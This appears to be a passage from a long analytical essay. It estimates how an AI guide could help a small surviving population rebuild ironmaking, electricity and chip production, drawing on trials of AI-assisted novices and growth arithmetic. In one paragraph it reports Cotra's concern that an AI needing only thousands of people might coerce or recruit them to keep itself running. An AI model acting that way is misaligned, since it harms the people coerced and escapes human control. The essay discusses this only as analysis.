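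Memory needs more attention than power because losing the model would be permanent. Suppose survivors keep three copies, each with a 5% chance of failing in any year, and replace failed copies at the end of the year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, which adds up to about 0.6% over 50 years. But a fire or flood could destroy all three at once if they were kept in the same building.

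Byrnes's simpler way of making chips looks less promising for replacing the guide's processors. He suggests drawing the patterns with an electron beam, which can produce very fine details without the enormous optical machines that modern factories use. Zeloof did this with a modified electron microscope, although at first he could not switch the beam off completely. The method is slow because the beam draws a pattern piece by piece. According to Tom's Hardware, one patterning step on a small chip can take far longer than a modern optical machine needs for a whole wafer.

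The time to draw one layer is

*t* = *D* × *A* / *I*,

where *D* is the electric charge that each square centimetre of photoresist needs, *A* is the area to draw and *I* is the beam's current. With typical values of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and one nanoampere, drawing 4 square centimetres takes 4.6 days. A large AI processor with 60 such layers would occupy one machine for about nine months. Byrnes knows the method is slow and imagines warehouses full of millions of these machines. An AI with unlimited time might build them, but a region of 100,000 people could not.

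### The deadline

How long the guide lasts depends on how many spare processors people can find as well as how long each one works. If survivors start with *N* working processors, the guide needs *M* of them, and half of those remaining fail every *h* years, it can keep running for

*h* × log₂(*N*/*M*) years.

| Processors at the start, for each one the guide needs | Half-life of 5 years | Half-life of 20 years |
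|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 17 years | 66 years |
| 1,000 | 50 years | 199 years |

The formula treats failures as random, but chips kept in similar conditions may wear out at about the same time, so the longest times in the table are the least reliable. The five-year half-life is roughly what AI Impacts' figure implies, and 20 years is a cautious version of Branwen's claim.

The first locally made chips might arrive 16 to 36 years after the start. A guide with ten times the processors it needs would probably last that long if people looked after the processors well, but might not if the processors ran hot. Processors good enough to replace the guide's own might take another 50 years or more, so it would probably need hundreds of spares for each one in use. People would have to collect these spares early, before the roofs over them began to leak. They should store most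 of the spares somewhere cool and dry, and run only as many processors as the work required.

The guide could also make its hardware last longer by running a smaller AI model. A model that ran on one processor instead of eight would have eight times as many spares per processor in use, which adds three half-lives, or 60 years if the half-life is 20 years. It would probably be a worse adviser, but it might still be able to teach a novice to read a thermometer or keep a furnace log. People could use the larger model only for difficult problems.

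If nobody outside the region can maintain the guide, it has to keep working until people can make suitable processors, or else pass on what it knows before it fails. It should start passing on its knowledge early in either case, because nobody would know in advance when it would fail.

Paper is the simplest backup. One salvaged laser printer, at 30 pages a minute, could print a thousand 300-page volumes of practical detail in a week, using about 750 kilograms of paper and several dozen toner cartridges. Once the last printer had broken, copying the same pages by hand, at ten a day per person, would take about 120 person-years. People could build a printing press instead, but they would have to set the type for every page.

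The guide's most valuable pages might record facts that no old library contains, such as which local clay survives the furnace, how much water the stream carries in a dry August, and how each workshop fixed its last failure. The guide should also include instructions for the region's actual tools, written in the local language, so that readers avoid the problem Blanco and colleagues foresee, in which people find a store of knowledge but can't understand it.

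Books can't replace practice, so each trade would also need several skilled people in different towns, each with apprentices. The guide could find out what it had failed to teach by having a workshop run without it for a month every year. If the smelters ruined a batch of iron that they could make with the guide's help, it would know what to teach next while it still could.

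## Trials of AI guiding unskilled people in physical work

The estimates so far assume that novices learn faster from a guide than from a book, and that they follow its advice. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in laboratories, clinics and small businesses. Their trials measure how much AI advice helps people with unfamiliar work, but they can't show how long it takes to learn to smelt iron.

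### Why written instructions fail

A study of laser builders gives one reason to doubt that advice is enough. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) describes seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser invented in Canada. Anyone who had built one before could make the simplest version in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked with one.

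In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains one reason copies of the laser failed. The circuit diagram showed a wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode. People who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser knew to build a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

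Visits often weren't enough either, because even the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be extremely accurate. A laboratory that tried to follow these instructions found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

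Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge to include things people *have not* put into words as well as things they *cannot*. The laser builders' problems seem to have come mostly from things people had not put into words. For example, the instruction "Keep this wire short" is easy to follow once somebody realises the length matters. Some scientists also kept useful facts to themselves by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing more.

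A guide that watches people work, as a master craftsman does, could solve many of these problems. It could see the capacitor on the bench, work out what the long wire would do and tell the builder to move the capacitor, even if she hadn't thought to ask. With cameras in several workshops, it could also compare a machine that worked with one that didn't.

Manual skills would be harder to teach through a camera, so how much a guide would help depends on how much of a craft is trained movement and how much is facts that nobody has written down. The trials below differ in how much the AI could see of what people were doing, so some test this reply better than others.

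### Chatbots in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025. Both groups worked without a human teacher on five tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

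Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, which only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

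Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, which suggested that chatbots made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). So the chatbots may have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success, but they probably did not triple it. On one task, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the chatbot group finished about six days sooner on average. A larger share of the chatbot group also reached each intermediate step the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22.

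Partial progress would matter more to survivors than it did in the trial, because they would not have to stop after eight weeks. If the ratio of 1.42 applied to learning speed, the five years that a novice might need to become good at scraping and fitting metal would fall to about three and a half, with an interval of 1.9 to 6.8 years. Biology is a poor stand-in for metalwork, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the effect. This effect is far smaller than the tenfold rise in output that Davidson and Hadshar guess AI-directed labour could bring.

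The chatbots had no live view of the work. Participants could photograph what they had done and ask about it, but four in ten of those with chatbots never did. Novices also had trouble judging the answers. On one task, the chatbots often got technical details wrong. People using them for that task requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. On the one task where Hong and colleagues could compare levels of chatbot use, people who used the chatbots more did no better.

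Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey some skills better than text. A guide could show people old-world videos of the work, where they exist, or film one village's most skilled smelter and show the footage to other villages.

The AI might do better still by overlaying its instructions on the work. In 2003, Arthur Tang and colleagues asked people to assemble models from toy blocks, and found that using a headset to show each step in place on the model cut errors by 82%. Unlike toy blocks, though, the parts of a hand-built lathe often would not fit together.

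### A robot dog

AI made a bigger difference to people programming a robot. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who weren't robotics experts spent a day trying to get four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. Four of them, chosen at random, worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the other four worked without it.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. It gained most of its advantage in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. Online instructions for this were plentiful but sometimes wrong. The other team believed some of the wrong ones and gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint.

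The trial was very small, with only two teams of four. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow most people.

In a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) let a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, do most of the tasks alone, though a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved each step. Opus 4.7 needed less than 10 minutes for four tasks that had taken the original teams 181 minutes with Claude and 361 minutes without it. Ten months earlier, the best Claude model could not do these tasks without human help.

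However, Opus 4.7 still could not make the robot push the ball back accurately. People using a hand controller had learned to do this with some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting the next push. AI progress therefore greatly reduced the time needed to find out how the robot worked, but helped much less with a task that required fine control of movement. Survivors would have no robots, so they would have to learn all such movements themselves.

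### Ultrasound with live corrections

AI guidance for heart ultrasound comes much closer to having a master at one's side. The user presses a probe against the patient's chest and must tilt and turn it slightly to get a clear view. In some recent systems, an AI reads the image continuously and shows the user which way to move the probe.

In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested one of these systems with eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. The nurses had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients each. They then scanned 240 patients at hospitals in France and the United States, and experts scanned the same patients without AI. Five heart specialists judged the pictures without knowing who had taken them.

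All of the nurses' scans were good enough for the specialists to judge the size of the heart's two main pumping chambers, how well the left one was working and whether fluid had collected around the heart. Only 78% were good enough to judge the size of a large vein that leads into the heart, compared with 98% of the experts' scans.

These results are impressive for beginners, but every nurse used the AI, so the trial does not show how much of their success was due to it. Employees of the company that makes the software co-wrote the paper.

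Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, made the missing comparison on a small scale by having the same people look for one view of the heart with and without AI, in random order. The 14 novices had received only 20 minutes of teaching. With AI, they took a median of 136 seconds instead of 75, and their pictures were no better.

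Ten doctors with more experience did benefit, finding the correct angle in 60% of attempts with AI and 37% without it. Lenning and colleagues suspect that the novices could not yet move the probe well enough to follow the AI's corrections. If they are right, an AI guide should have beginners practise basic movements before it corrects the details.

The trial measured only the immediate effect of AI, because each person made just six scans. Lenning and colleagues also summarise earlier randomised trials of longer training. In one, medical students who had an hour of training with AI did about as well afterwards as students who had an hour with a human instructor. In another, junior doctors who practised with AI for two weeks became faster and took better pictures than a comparison group, but they had also practised more than twice as often.

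Both groups took their final tests without the AI, so the results show that people can keep a skill they learned with an AI's help. This is encouraging for survivors whose AI guide might one day break down. The comparison with human instructors is also the most direct test of whether an AI can replace a master, though an hour of teaching is a tiny part of an apprenticeship.

Results outside big hospitals have been worse. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026) trained six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers in rural and remote Australia. The trainees scanned 181 patients. Despite online lessons, a day of in-person training and video coaching on request, they got usable pictures from beside the breastbone in 72% of patients and from lower on the chest in 55%, but from both places in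 only 45%.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an earlier hospital trial of software from the same company, in which eight nurses took pictures good enough for judging the left pumping chamber in 98.8% of 240 patients. The Australian trial used a different machine and a different standard, which may explain part of the gap. Its users also worked in clinics with little specialist support, which is closer to how survivors would work.

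It is unclear whether the Australian users improved with practice. Their scans were more often usable from the eleventh onwards, but doctors made 110 of the 181 scans, and the doctors' pictures were better. Wright and colleagues no longer found a clear effect of experience once they allowed for differences between individual users.

AI has also guided novice health workers in scanning lungs. In a study at several hospitals, described in *Advances in bedside imaging*, their scans did not differ significantly in quality from experts' scans. But *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* notes that most trials of AI-guided scanning measure success by whether experts find the images adequate. An adequate image does not guarantee a correct diagnosis or a healthier patient. Similarly, an AI could teach smelters to produce a flame of the right colour, and their iron could still come out brittle.

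Ultrasound is an unusually favourable case for AI guidance. The image contains most of the information the AI needs about the probe's position, and developers can train the software on many scans that experts have already labelled. An AI watching a charcoal furnace would see only its outside, and would have few recordings of similar furnaces to learn from. Its image recognition might also fail in unfamiliar surroundings. In Project Fetch, the team with Claude trained a program to recognise its green ball, but the robot at first could not find the ball on green artificial grass.

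### Whether people act on good advice

A person told to tilt a probe has little to decide. Much of a guide's advice would be about more open questions, such as which crop to try or whether a smith should take on another apprentice, and people would have to decide how to act on it.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI advice on 640 small business owners in Kenya. They randomly chose some owners to use a GPT-4-based WhatsApp assistant that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received a written business guide.

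On average, the assistant had no clear effect on sales and profits. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made weaker businesses perform nearly 10% worse and may have made stronger ones perform over 15% better. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, presents this as a warning against substituting AI for expertise.

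The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they used different suggestions. Owners of weaker businesses were especially likely to cut prices and pay for advertising, which loses money if it does not bring in enough customers. Owners of stronger businesses chose ideas that suited their situation, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

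A guide that could see each business might have avoided some of this by recommending one change instead of several, checking the accounts a few weeks later and telling the owner to stop if she was losing money. The trial did not test such a guide, but it suggests that the villages with the best judgement would gain most from general advice. A guide should therefore give the other villages more specific instructions and check on them more often.

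The written guide had almost no effect. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned it when describing what they had changed in their businesses. Survivors would have stronger reasons to read a manual, especially if nobody nearby could make iron, but a printed library might still go unread unless teachers used it in their lessons.

Farmers have responded somewhat better to advice by phone. In 2019, the economists Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined the results of trials in India and sub-Saharan Africa. They found that phone advice raised harvests by about 4% and the odds of using a recommended product, such as a fertiliser, by 22%. Most of the advice came as text messages or recordings, so an AI that could look at a sick plant might do better, although survivors would have nowhere to buy the fertiliser it recommended.

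Even a 4% larger harvest could matter to people living close to subsistence. A family that eats 80% of what it grows has 20% left over. If its harvest rises by 4% and it eats the same amount, its surplus grows by a fifth.

People's trust in the guide would probably change with experience. In an experiment on forecasting, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it was more accurate than a person. Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, though experts gave it less. Both teams mostly studied numerical estimates, where following bad advice does little harm.

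Hong and colleagues found that between the second and eighth weeks of practical work, people with chatbots came to think the chatbots helped them less, while people without them became more confident that chatbots would have helped. An AI guide could lose people's trust early, because it would make most of its mistakes before it had learned about the local clay and ore. It might keep more of that trust if it began with advice whose benefits people could see within days, such as how to make water safe to drink.

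People can also trust a guide too much, as officials trusted the foreign engineer at Kamaishi, and orders from above can make them afraid to report that its advice has failed. Another risk is that they let it do their thinking. In Project Fetch, members of both teams suspected that the team without Claude would have done better on a quiz about the robot's software. That team asked 44% more questions, because its members had to work things out with one another. To teach people to manage without it, a guide would sometimes have to let them struggle.

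### How far the results apply to survivors

The people in these trials differed from a low-tech group in several ways, and few did the work long enough to become skilled.

| Trial | People with AI | What the AI had to go on | Time or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology laboratory | 77 novices, most of them undergraduates | Typed questions and some photographs | Eight weeks |
| Robot dog | Four Anthropic staff | Typed questions and computer code | One day |
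| Heart ultrasound in two hospitals | Eight nurses | Live ultrasound pictures | 30 patients each |
| Heart ultrasound with and without AI | 14 novices and 10 experienced doctors | Live ultrasound pictures | Six scans each |
| Heart ultrasound in rural Australia | Ten health workers | Live ultrasound pictures | 181 scans in total |
| Kenyan businesses | Owners with a median age of 26, typically with a degree | Typed questions | About two months |

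Nearly all the participants in these trials could read well and had years of schooling. An AI guide could talk to people who can't read, but those people would find it harder to keep a furnace log or check a measurement against a drawing. The organisers also supplied the equipment, whether a stocked laboratory, a robot or an ultrasound machine. Survivors would have to make many of their tools first, and a mistake with a home-made tool could waste weeks of work.

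The trials could also understate what an AI guide would achieve. The Kenyan owners used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the laboratory novices mostly used models from the first half of 2025. None of these people had an AI that watched them all day, remembered every earlier mistake and compared their work with that of a hundred other workshops. Survivors would also have years to practise and a strong motive to learn, because they would badly need the iron.

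Smelting iron in a bloomery would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give some teams of novices a handbook, some an AI with cameras and some an experienced smelter, then count how many smelts each team needed to make a usable bar. If every team smelted once a week, the trial would take about a year.

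## How many people it takes and how fast capacity can grow

Even if an AI can teach one person to smelt iron, other people still have to dig the ore, grow food and learn every other trade. In a debate with Lee about an AI that directs people through earpieces, Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough for the AI to keep itself running. Lee thought it would take far more, probably tens of millions.

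Cotra and Lee were picturing different workforces. Cotra's thousand people would work alongside millions of robots and do only the awkward tasks left over, as people do in almost fully automated factories today. Lee thinks such tasks exist throughout the economy, such as cutting timber, climbing poles to replace cables and crawling through narrow spaces to connect them. A robot might do 99% of such a job, but a person has to be there for the rest. If a product needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, so the workers could not all live in one place. Their disagreement about tacit knowledge also matters, because an AI that could not learn what chip workers know would need those workers as well.

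Neither Cotra nor Lee has counted the jobs involved. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map every step of producing these systems and track how the number changes. The number matters to her because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit them. She thinks AI systems that need nobody might exist within five years and probably will within ten. Lee's median guess is 50 years, partly because he doubts that robots will soon be as durable as human bodies.

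Survivors would have durable bodies but no robots, so they would need far more people than Cotra imagines to match the output of her mixed workforce. The four milestones require much less output than that.

### The smallest population that could do it

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that it takes between 100 million and one billion people to maintain modern technology. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes his reasons. The upper figure is roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. He based the lower figure on the need for specialists. Civil aviation alone might need half a million people, and a trade with only 500 members would have to train about 20 newcomers a year, plus future teachers and extra trainees to allow for dropouts.

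Quiggin (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, uses history to set an upper limit on the number of people needed. In the second half of the twentieth century, the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needed, apart from some raw materials, and they had fewer than a billion people until 1980. He also makes a second estimate from the United States, which he says has 400 million people. He adds 100 million people abroad to make its imports and another 100 million to supply those workers, for a total of 600 million. The US population is actually nearer 340 million, which would bring his total down to about 540 million.

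Quiggin's two figures show that populations of those sizes were enough, but not that smaller ones would fail. The economist Tyler Cowen, responding on Marginal Revolution to Stross, guessed that if the world had only one billion people, mostly from rich countries, they would be about 15% poorer than they were in 2010. If he is right, a shrinking population would lose wealth gradually rather than suddenly lose its technology at some threshold.

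People who plan Mars colonies often suggest smaller numbers. Fortune (2017) reported that Elon Musk wrote that a self-sustaining city there would need at least one million people. One simulation found that 22 people could run a Mars habitat, but it assumed some contact with Earth. Anamaria Berea, one of the researchers behind the simulation, told Universe Today that she did not think a fully self-sustaining colony could exist, because isolated villages and even countries have not thrived.

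The number of people needed depends heavily on how much such a colony has to produce. *How to Industrialize Mars* (2018) suggests that a steelworks like Australia's largest, which has 16,000 employees and makes about 3 million tonnes a year, would probably be too small for a self-sustaining Martian city. That output is 3,000 times what the first milestone requires.

The first three milestones need roughly the technology of the 1850s. Great Britain had about 21 million people in 1851, when its toolmakers were among the best in the world. It had about half as many in 1801, soon after Maudslay built his screw-cutting lathe. Most of these people had nothing to do with machine tools, so both populations are also upper limits on the number needed. For chips, the upper limit is a little over 200 million, the population of the United States when Intel made the 4004.

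Another approach is to count trades. A region of 100,000 people might have 50,000 workers. If 80% of them farm, 10,000 do something else. Suppose half of those weave, build houses, cart goods, teach or look after the sick, which leaves 5,000 for industry. If each industrial trade needs at least ten people, so that it can survive a few deaths and still train apprentices, the region can support up to 500 of them. On Stross's ratio, a trade of ten would need one newcomer every two and a half years.

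Five hundred trades seems like plenty for a foundry, a machine shop and a power station. Nobody has listed the trades needed to make chips, but five hundred might not be enough once you include those that purify the acids, grind the lenses and make the instruments to test them.

With a guide, each trade would need fewer people to survive. One person could practise several rare trades with its help, and a trade would not disappear when its last member died. Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, connected Stross's question with the theory that small populations lose skills, but cautioned that the theory seemed to rest more on modelling than on evidence. If the theory is right, a guide would be especially valuable to small groups. But a group would still need enough people to do the work, because one person cannot work in a mine and a glassworks on the same day.

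### How much more each person could produce

In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar guess that output would rise tenfold under AI direction. They multiply three factors to get 12, then round down. The factors come from differences between workers and firms in today's economy. For example, the very best workers in a firm produce about 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.

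The last column of the table guesses how much of each gain would be available to a farming town.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar's factor | Factor in a farming town |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.04 to 2 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1 to 1.5 |
| More people doing manual work | 2 | 1 to 1.2 |
| All three together | 12 | About 1.04 to 3.6 |

The low estimate for workers is 4%, the amount by which phone advice raised harvests in earlier trials. Organisation would matter less than in a modern economy because most farming households already manage their own work, although a guide could help them share ploughs, store grain and dig wells together. The last factor is small because nearly everyone already works with their hands, and any gain would come from the quiet months of the farming year. If 4,000 farmers each had 60 spare days, they could do 240,000 days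 of other work, as much as 960 people working 250 days a year.

Carl Shulman, who researches the economic effects of advanced AI, made an argument similar to Davidson and Hadshar's in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said an untrained worker with a smartphone and a headset would become highly productive "by just being the hands for an AI". He thought that raising workers everywhere to rich-country levels might multiply output by five or ten, but he called this view naive because it ignored the delay in building new tools for them. Survivors would spend most of their effort building such tools.

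### How fast equipment could multiply

Once a region has one working furnace, generator or lathe, the speed of recovery depends on how fast it can make more. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and factories could initially double in number in about a year. They start from American manufacturing, which they say produced "$2.6bn" of value in 2022 with "$5.4bn" of buildings and equipment. Both figures must be in trillions, because American manufacturing is about a thousand times that large, but the mistake doesn't affect their ratio. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a starting doubling time of about 2.1 years.

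They then suppose AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to between six months and a year. They assume the savings from running day and night would outweigh the cost of labour. A second calculation, based on how long a robot would take to earn the cost of building another, also gives about a year. But at the end of their appendix they expect the first doublings to take "a few years", a safer estimate given such rough evidence. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

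Shulman is more optimistic, expecting the robot industry to double in less than a year at first and then in months. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he says that TSMC, the leading chip maker, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 from plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. He also allows for the large cost of hurrying. A factory normally pays for itself over about ten years, so requiring it to do so in one makes its yearly cost about ten times as high. He thinks cheaper labour and better technology would make up for this.

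These calculations assume that factories spend everything they produce on making more factories. People need to eat, and they want pots, ploughs and stoves. If *q* is the value that a year's work produces for each unit of equipment, *s* is the share of it that goes into new equipment and *d* is the share of old equipment that wears out each year, the stock of equipment grows at a yearly rate of

*s* × *q* − *d*,

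and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate. The table uses the American ratio, which makes *q* about 0.48, and assumes that 5% of the equipment wears out each year.

| Share of output that goes into new equipment | Doubling time at the American ratio | Doubling time if equipment produces half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 years | Never |
| 50% | 3.6 years | 10 years |
| 100% | 1.6 years | 3.6 years |

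In the case marked "never", new equipment does not quite replace what wears out. A low-tech workshop might do better than the American ratio, because a smith with an anvil and a few files has very little equipment for the amount of work he does. But people would need most of his output for immediate uses, so only a small share would be left for new tools.

Historical doubling times are longer than Davidson and Hadshar's. British furnaces made about 68,000 tons of pig iron in 1788 and about 2.5 million in 1850, so output doubled roughly every 12 years. Soviet pig iron output rose from 3.3 million tonnes in 1928 to 14.5 million in 1937, doubling about every four years, but it relied on imported equipment that the government paid for by taking food from hungry farmers. A guided region might beat the British pace, because British ironmasters were still working out their methods and made iron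 only when they could sell it, but doubling in two years would be very fast.

Shulman and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also explain that economies normally can't keep doubling their equipment this quickly because people have to operate it, and the number of people grows slowly. As factories multiply, each gets fewer workers, so each new factory is worth less than the last. The AI economy they describe avoids this limit by building robots, which survivors could not build. A workshop that started with 20 people could double its staff only five times before the next doubling required more than 1,000 people.

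### Farmers and everyone else

A town of 10,000 might have 5,000 people able to work. If 80% of them have to farm, 1,000 are left for other work, and most of those already have jobs as millers, weavers, builders and so on. The town's ironworks needs 15 to 25 people, which would hardly affect this balance. But a machine shop, a power plant, a school and a chemical works would each need more people, and some would produce nothing useful for years.

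If food production per farm worker rises by a fraction *g*, the share of workers who must farm falls from 80% to 80% / (1 + *g*).

| Rise in food per farm worker | Farmers needed | Free for other work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 4% | 3,846 | 1,154 |
| 25% | 3,200 | 1,800 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The 4% rise frees about 150 people who do not yet have another job, enough to staff the ironworks several times over. A 25% rise frees 800. In a region with poor farming, a guide might achieve this by teaching people to rotate grain with clover or beans, save the best seed, use manure properly and keep rats out of the granary. By about 1800, only around a third of British workers farmed, and they used almost no engines in the fields, so farming can improve greatly without industry. But Britain's improvement took centuries, some of its food came from abroad, and many of the gains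 depended on better livestock and drained land as well as knowledge.

The table also counts every extra sack of grain as food for someone who does not farm, which is optimistic. Hungry families would eat some of it. A heavier crop also takes longer to harvest, so the town might still need nearly everyone in the fields for a few weeks each year. China's leaders ignored that limit in 1958. A guide should schedule woodcutting, charcoal burning and canal digging for the quiet months, and keep only the furnace crews and toolmakers at work all year.

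### Growing in number or joining up

A group could get more workers by having more children, but this is slow. If a population grows at a steady rate *r*, the time it takes to get from *P*₀ people to *P* is

ln(*P*/*P*₀)/*r*.

Growing from 10,000 people to 10 million takes 345 years at 2% a year and 230 years at 3%. A group of one million growing at 2.5% would reach 10 million in 92 years.

| People at the start | Years to reach 10 million at 1% | At 2% | At 3% | At 4% |
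|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 691 | 345 | 230 | 173 |
| 100,000 | 461 | 230 | 154 | 115 |
| 1 million | 230 | 115 | 77 | 58 |
| 5 million | 69 | 35 | 23 | 17 |

Wiblin puts the fastest human population growth at about 4% a year, under very good conditions. The Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, grew by about 4.2% a year, from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950. They had plenty of land and access to modern goods and medicine. Most farming societies before industrialisation grew by far less than 1% a year.

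Many low-tech populations grew slowly because so many children died. Suppose women have five children on average and a generation lasts 28 years. If half of the children live to become parents, the population grows by about 0.8% a year. If 85% do, it grows by about 2.7%. Growing from 10,000 people to 10 million would take about 870 years at the first rate and 260 at the second. An AI guide could save many of these children by teaching hygiene and how to treat diarrhoea.

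The benefit to industry would come slowly, though. A child eats for about 15 years before doing an adult's work, so with faster growth each of the town's farmers would at first have to feed more people. Parents who no longer expected to lose children might also choose to have fewer. At half a hectare of crops each, 10 million people would need 50,000 square kilometres of farmland, about the area of Slovakia.

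Joining existing groups would be far quicker than waiting for one to grow. A hundred groups of 10,000 people total a million, and one such group growing at 2.5% a year would need 184 years to reach that size. If a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would survive, which is within or close to Stross's range, but they would be scattered across the world. A guide with radio links could tell each group what the others had, help them agree on standard sizes for bolts and bearings, and keep a record of debts that all sides could inspect.

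Carting ore and charcoal 300 kilometres would take more labour than smelting, so each region would have to make its own iron or live near a river or coast. Light, valuable goods would be easier to move. A rider could carry a year's supply of silicon wafers for many regions in a saddlebag. One well-placed group could specialise in chips, another in bearings and a third in drills and files, while others sent them food. This would ease the shortage of trades, since a network of a million people could support ten times as many trades as a region of 100,000. It would also expose every group to any war, epidemic or quarrel that closed the roads.

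### Adding up the years

Cotra, Lee, Davidson, Hadshar and Shulman all start from a world whose factories still work, and there seems to be no published estimate for survivors with a guide. A rough one has to combine the time to build a first working plant with the time to multiply it:

total time = *F* + *n* × *D*.

Here *F* is the time until the first plant works, *D* is the doubling time, and *n* is the number of doublings needed, which equals log₂(target output / first plant's output).

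The table applies this to a region of 100,000 people with no usable ruins, using the first-plant times estimated earlier. The assumed yearly outputs are 300 tonnes of iron from the first blast furnace (like Kamaishi's small ones), 50,000 kilowatt-hours from the first generator, and ten good chips from the first chip workshop.

| Milestone | First plant | Doublings needed | Total if *D* is 2 years | If *D* is 5 years | If *D* is 10 years |
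|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk iron | 2 to 6 years | 1.7 | 5 to 9 years | 11 to 15 years | 19 to 23 years |
| Electricity | 3 to 6 years | 11 | 25 to 28 years | 58 to 61 years | 113 to 116 years |
| Integrated circuits | 16 to 36 years | 6.6 | 29 to 49 years | 49 to 69 years | 82 to 102 years |

The iron milestone would take about four years longer than the table gives because it requires five years of steady production. The table omits machine tools because that milestone requires only three good lathes. Reaching it would take about 6 to 16 years, including the blast furnace.

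The formula is least reliable for iron, because iron capacity does not have to grow through a slow series of doublings. A town needs only 15 people to make 100 tonnes a year, so once the first furnace had worked for a season, the region could train three more crews beside it and build three more furnaces at once. It would need suitable ore and enough people who could judge how a furnace was running.

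Electricity is harder because the region would need about 2,000 plants of the assumed size. Suppose the first plant takes five years and each doubling of the number of plants takes another five.

| What changes | Years to the electricity milestone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| The first plant takes half as long | 58 |
| The region starts with 16 plants instead of one | 40 |
| The doubling time is halved | 33 |

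Helping people build the first generator sooner would therefore save little time. A guide would save more by making the later ones faster to build, for example by settling on one design early, having one workshop wind all the coils, and sending each new crew to learn at a working plant. Salvage helps by raising the starting number, as long as the salvaged machines last until people can make replacements. A few large water turbines would also take far fewer doublings than thousands of mills, but they would require bigger castings and better bearings.

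In the fastest case, the supply of workers would eventually limit growth. If a mill and its generator take five person-years to build, and the region can spare 1,000 workers, it can add at most 200 mills a year. If the number of mills doubled every two years, growth would reach this limit after about 18 years, at nearly 600 mills. The remaining 1,400 of the 2,000 mills would take another seven years, about three more than if doubling had continued. If mills last 20 years, replacing old ones would eventually take half of the workers' time.

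Population matters most for chips. If 100,000 people were too few and the region needed a million, it would have to grow at 2 to 3% a year for 77 to 115 years, or find partners. Some of this growth could happen while people were building furnaces and lathes, so the wait for chips would be the longer of the two times, not their sum. In most of these cases, an AI guide with only a few spare processors would stop working before the wait ended.
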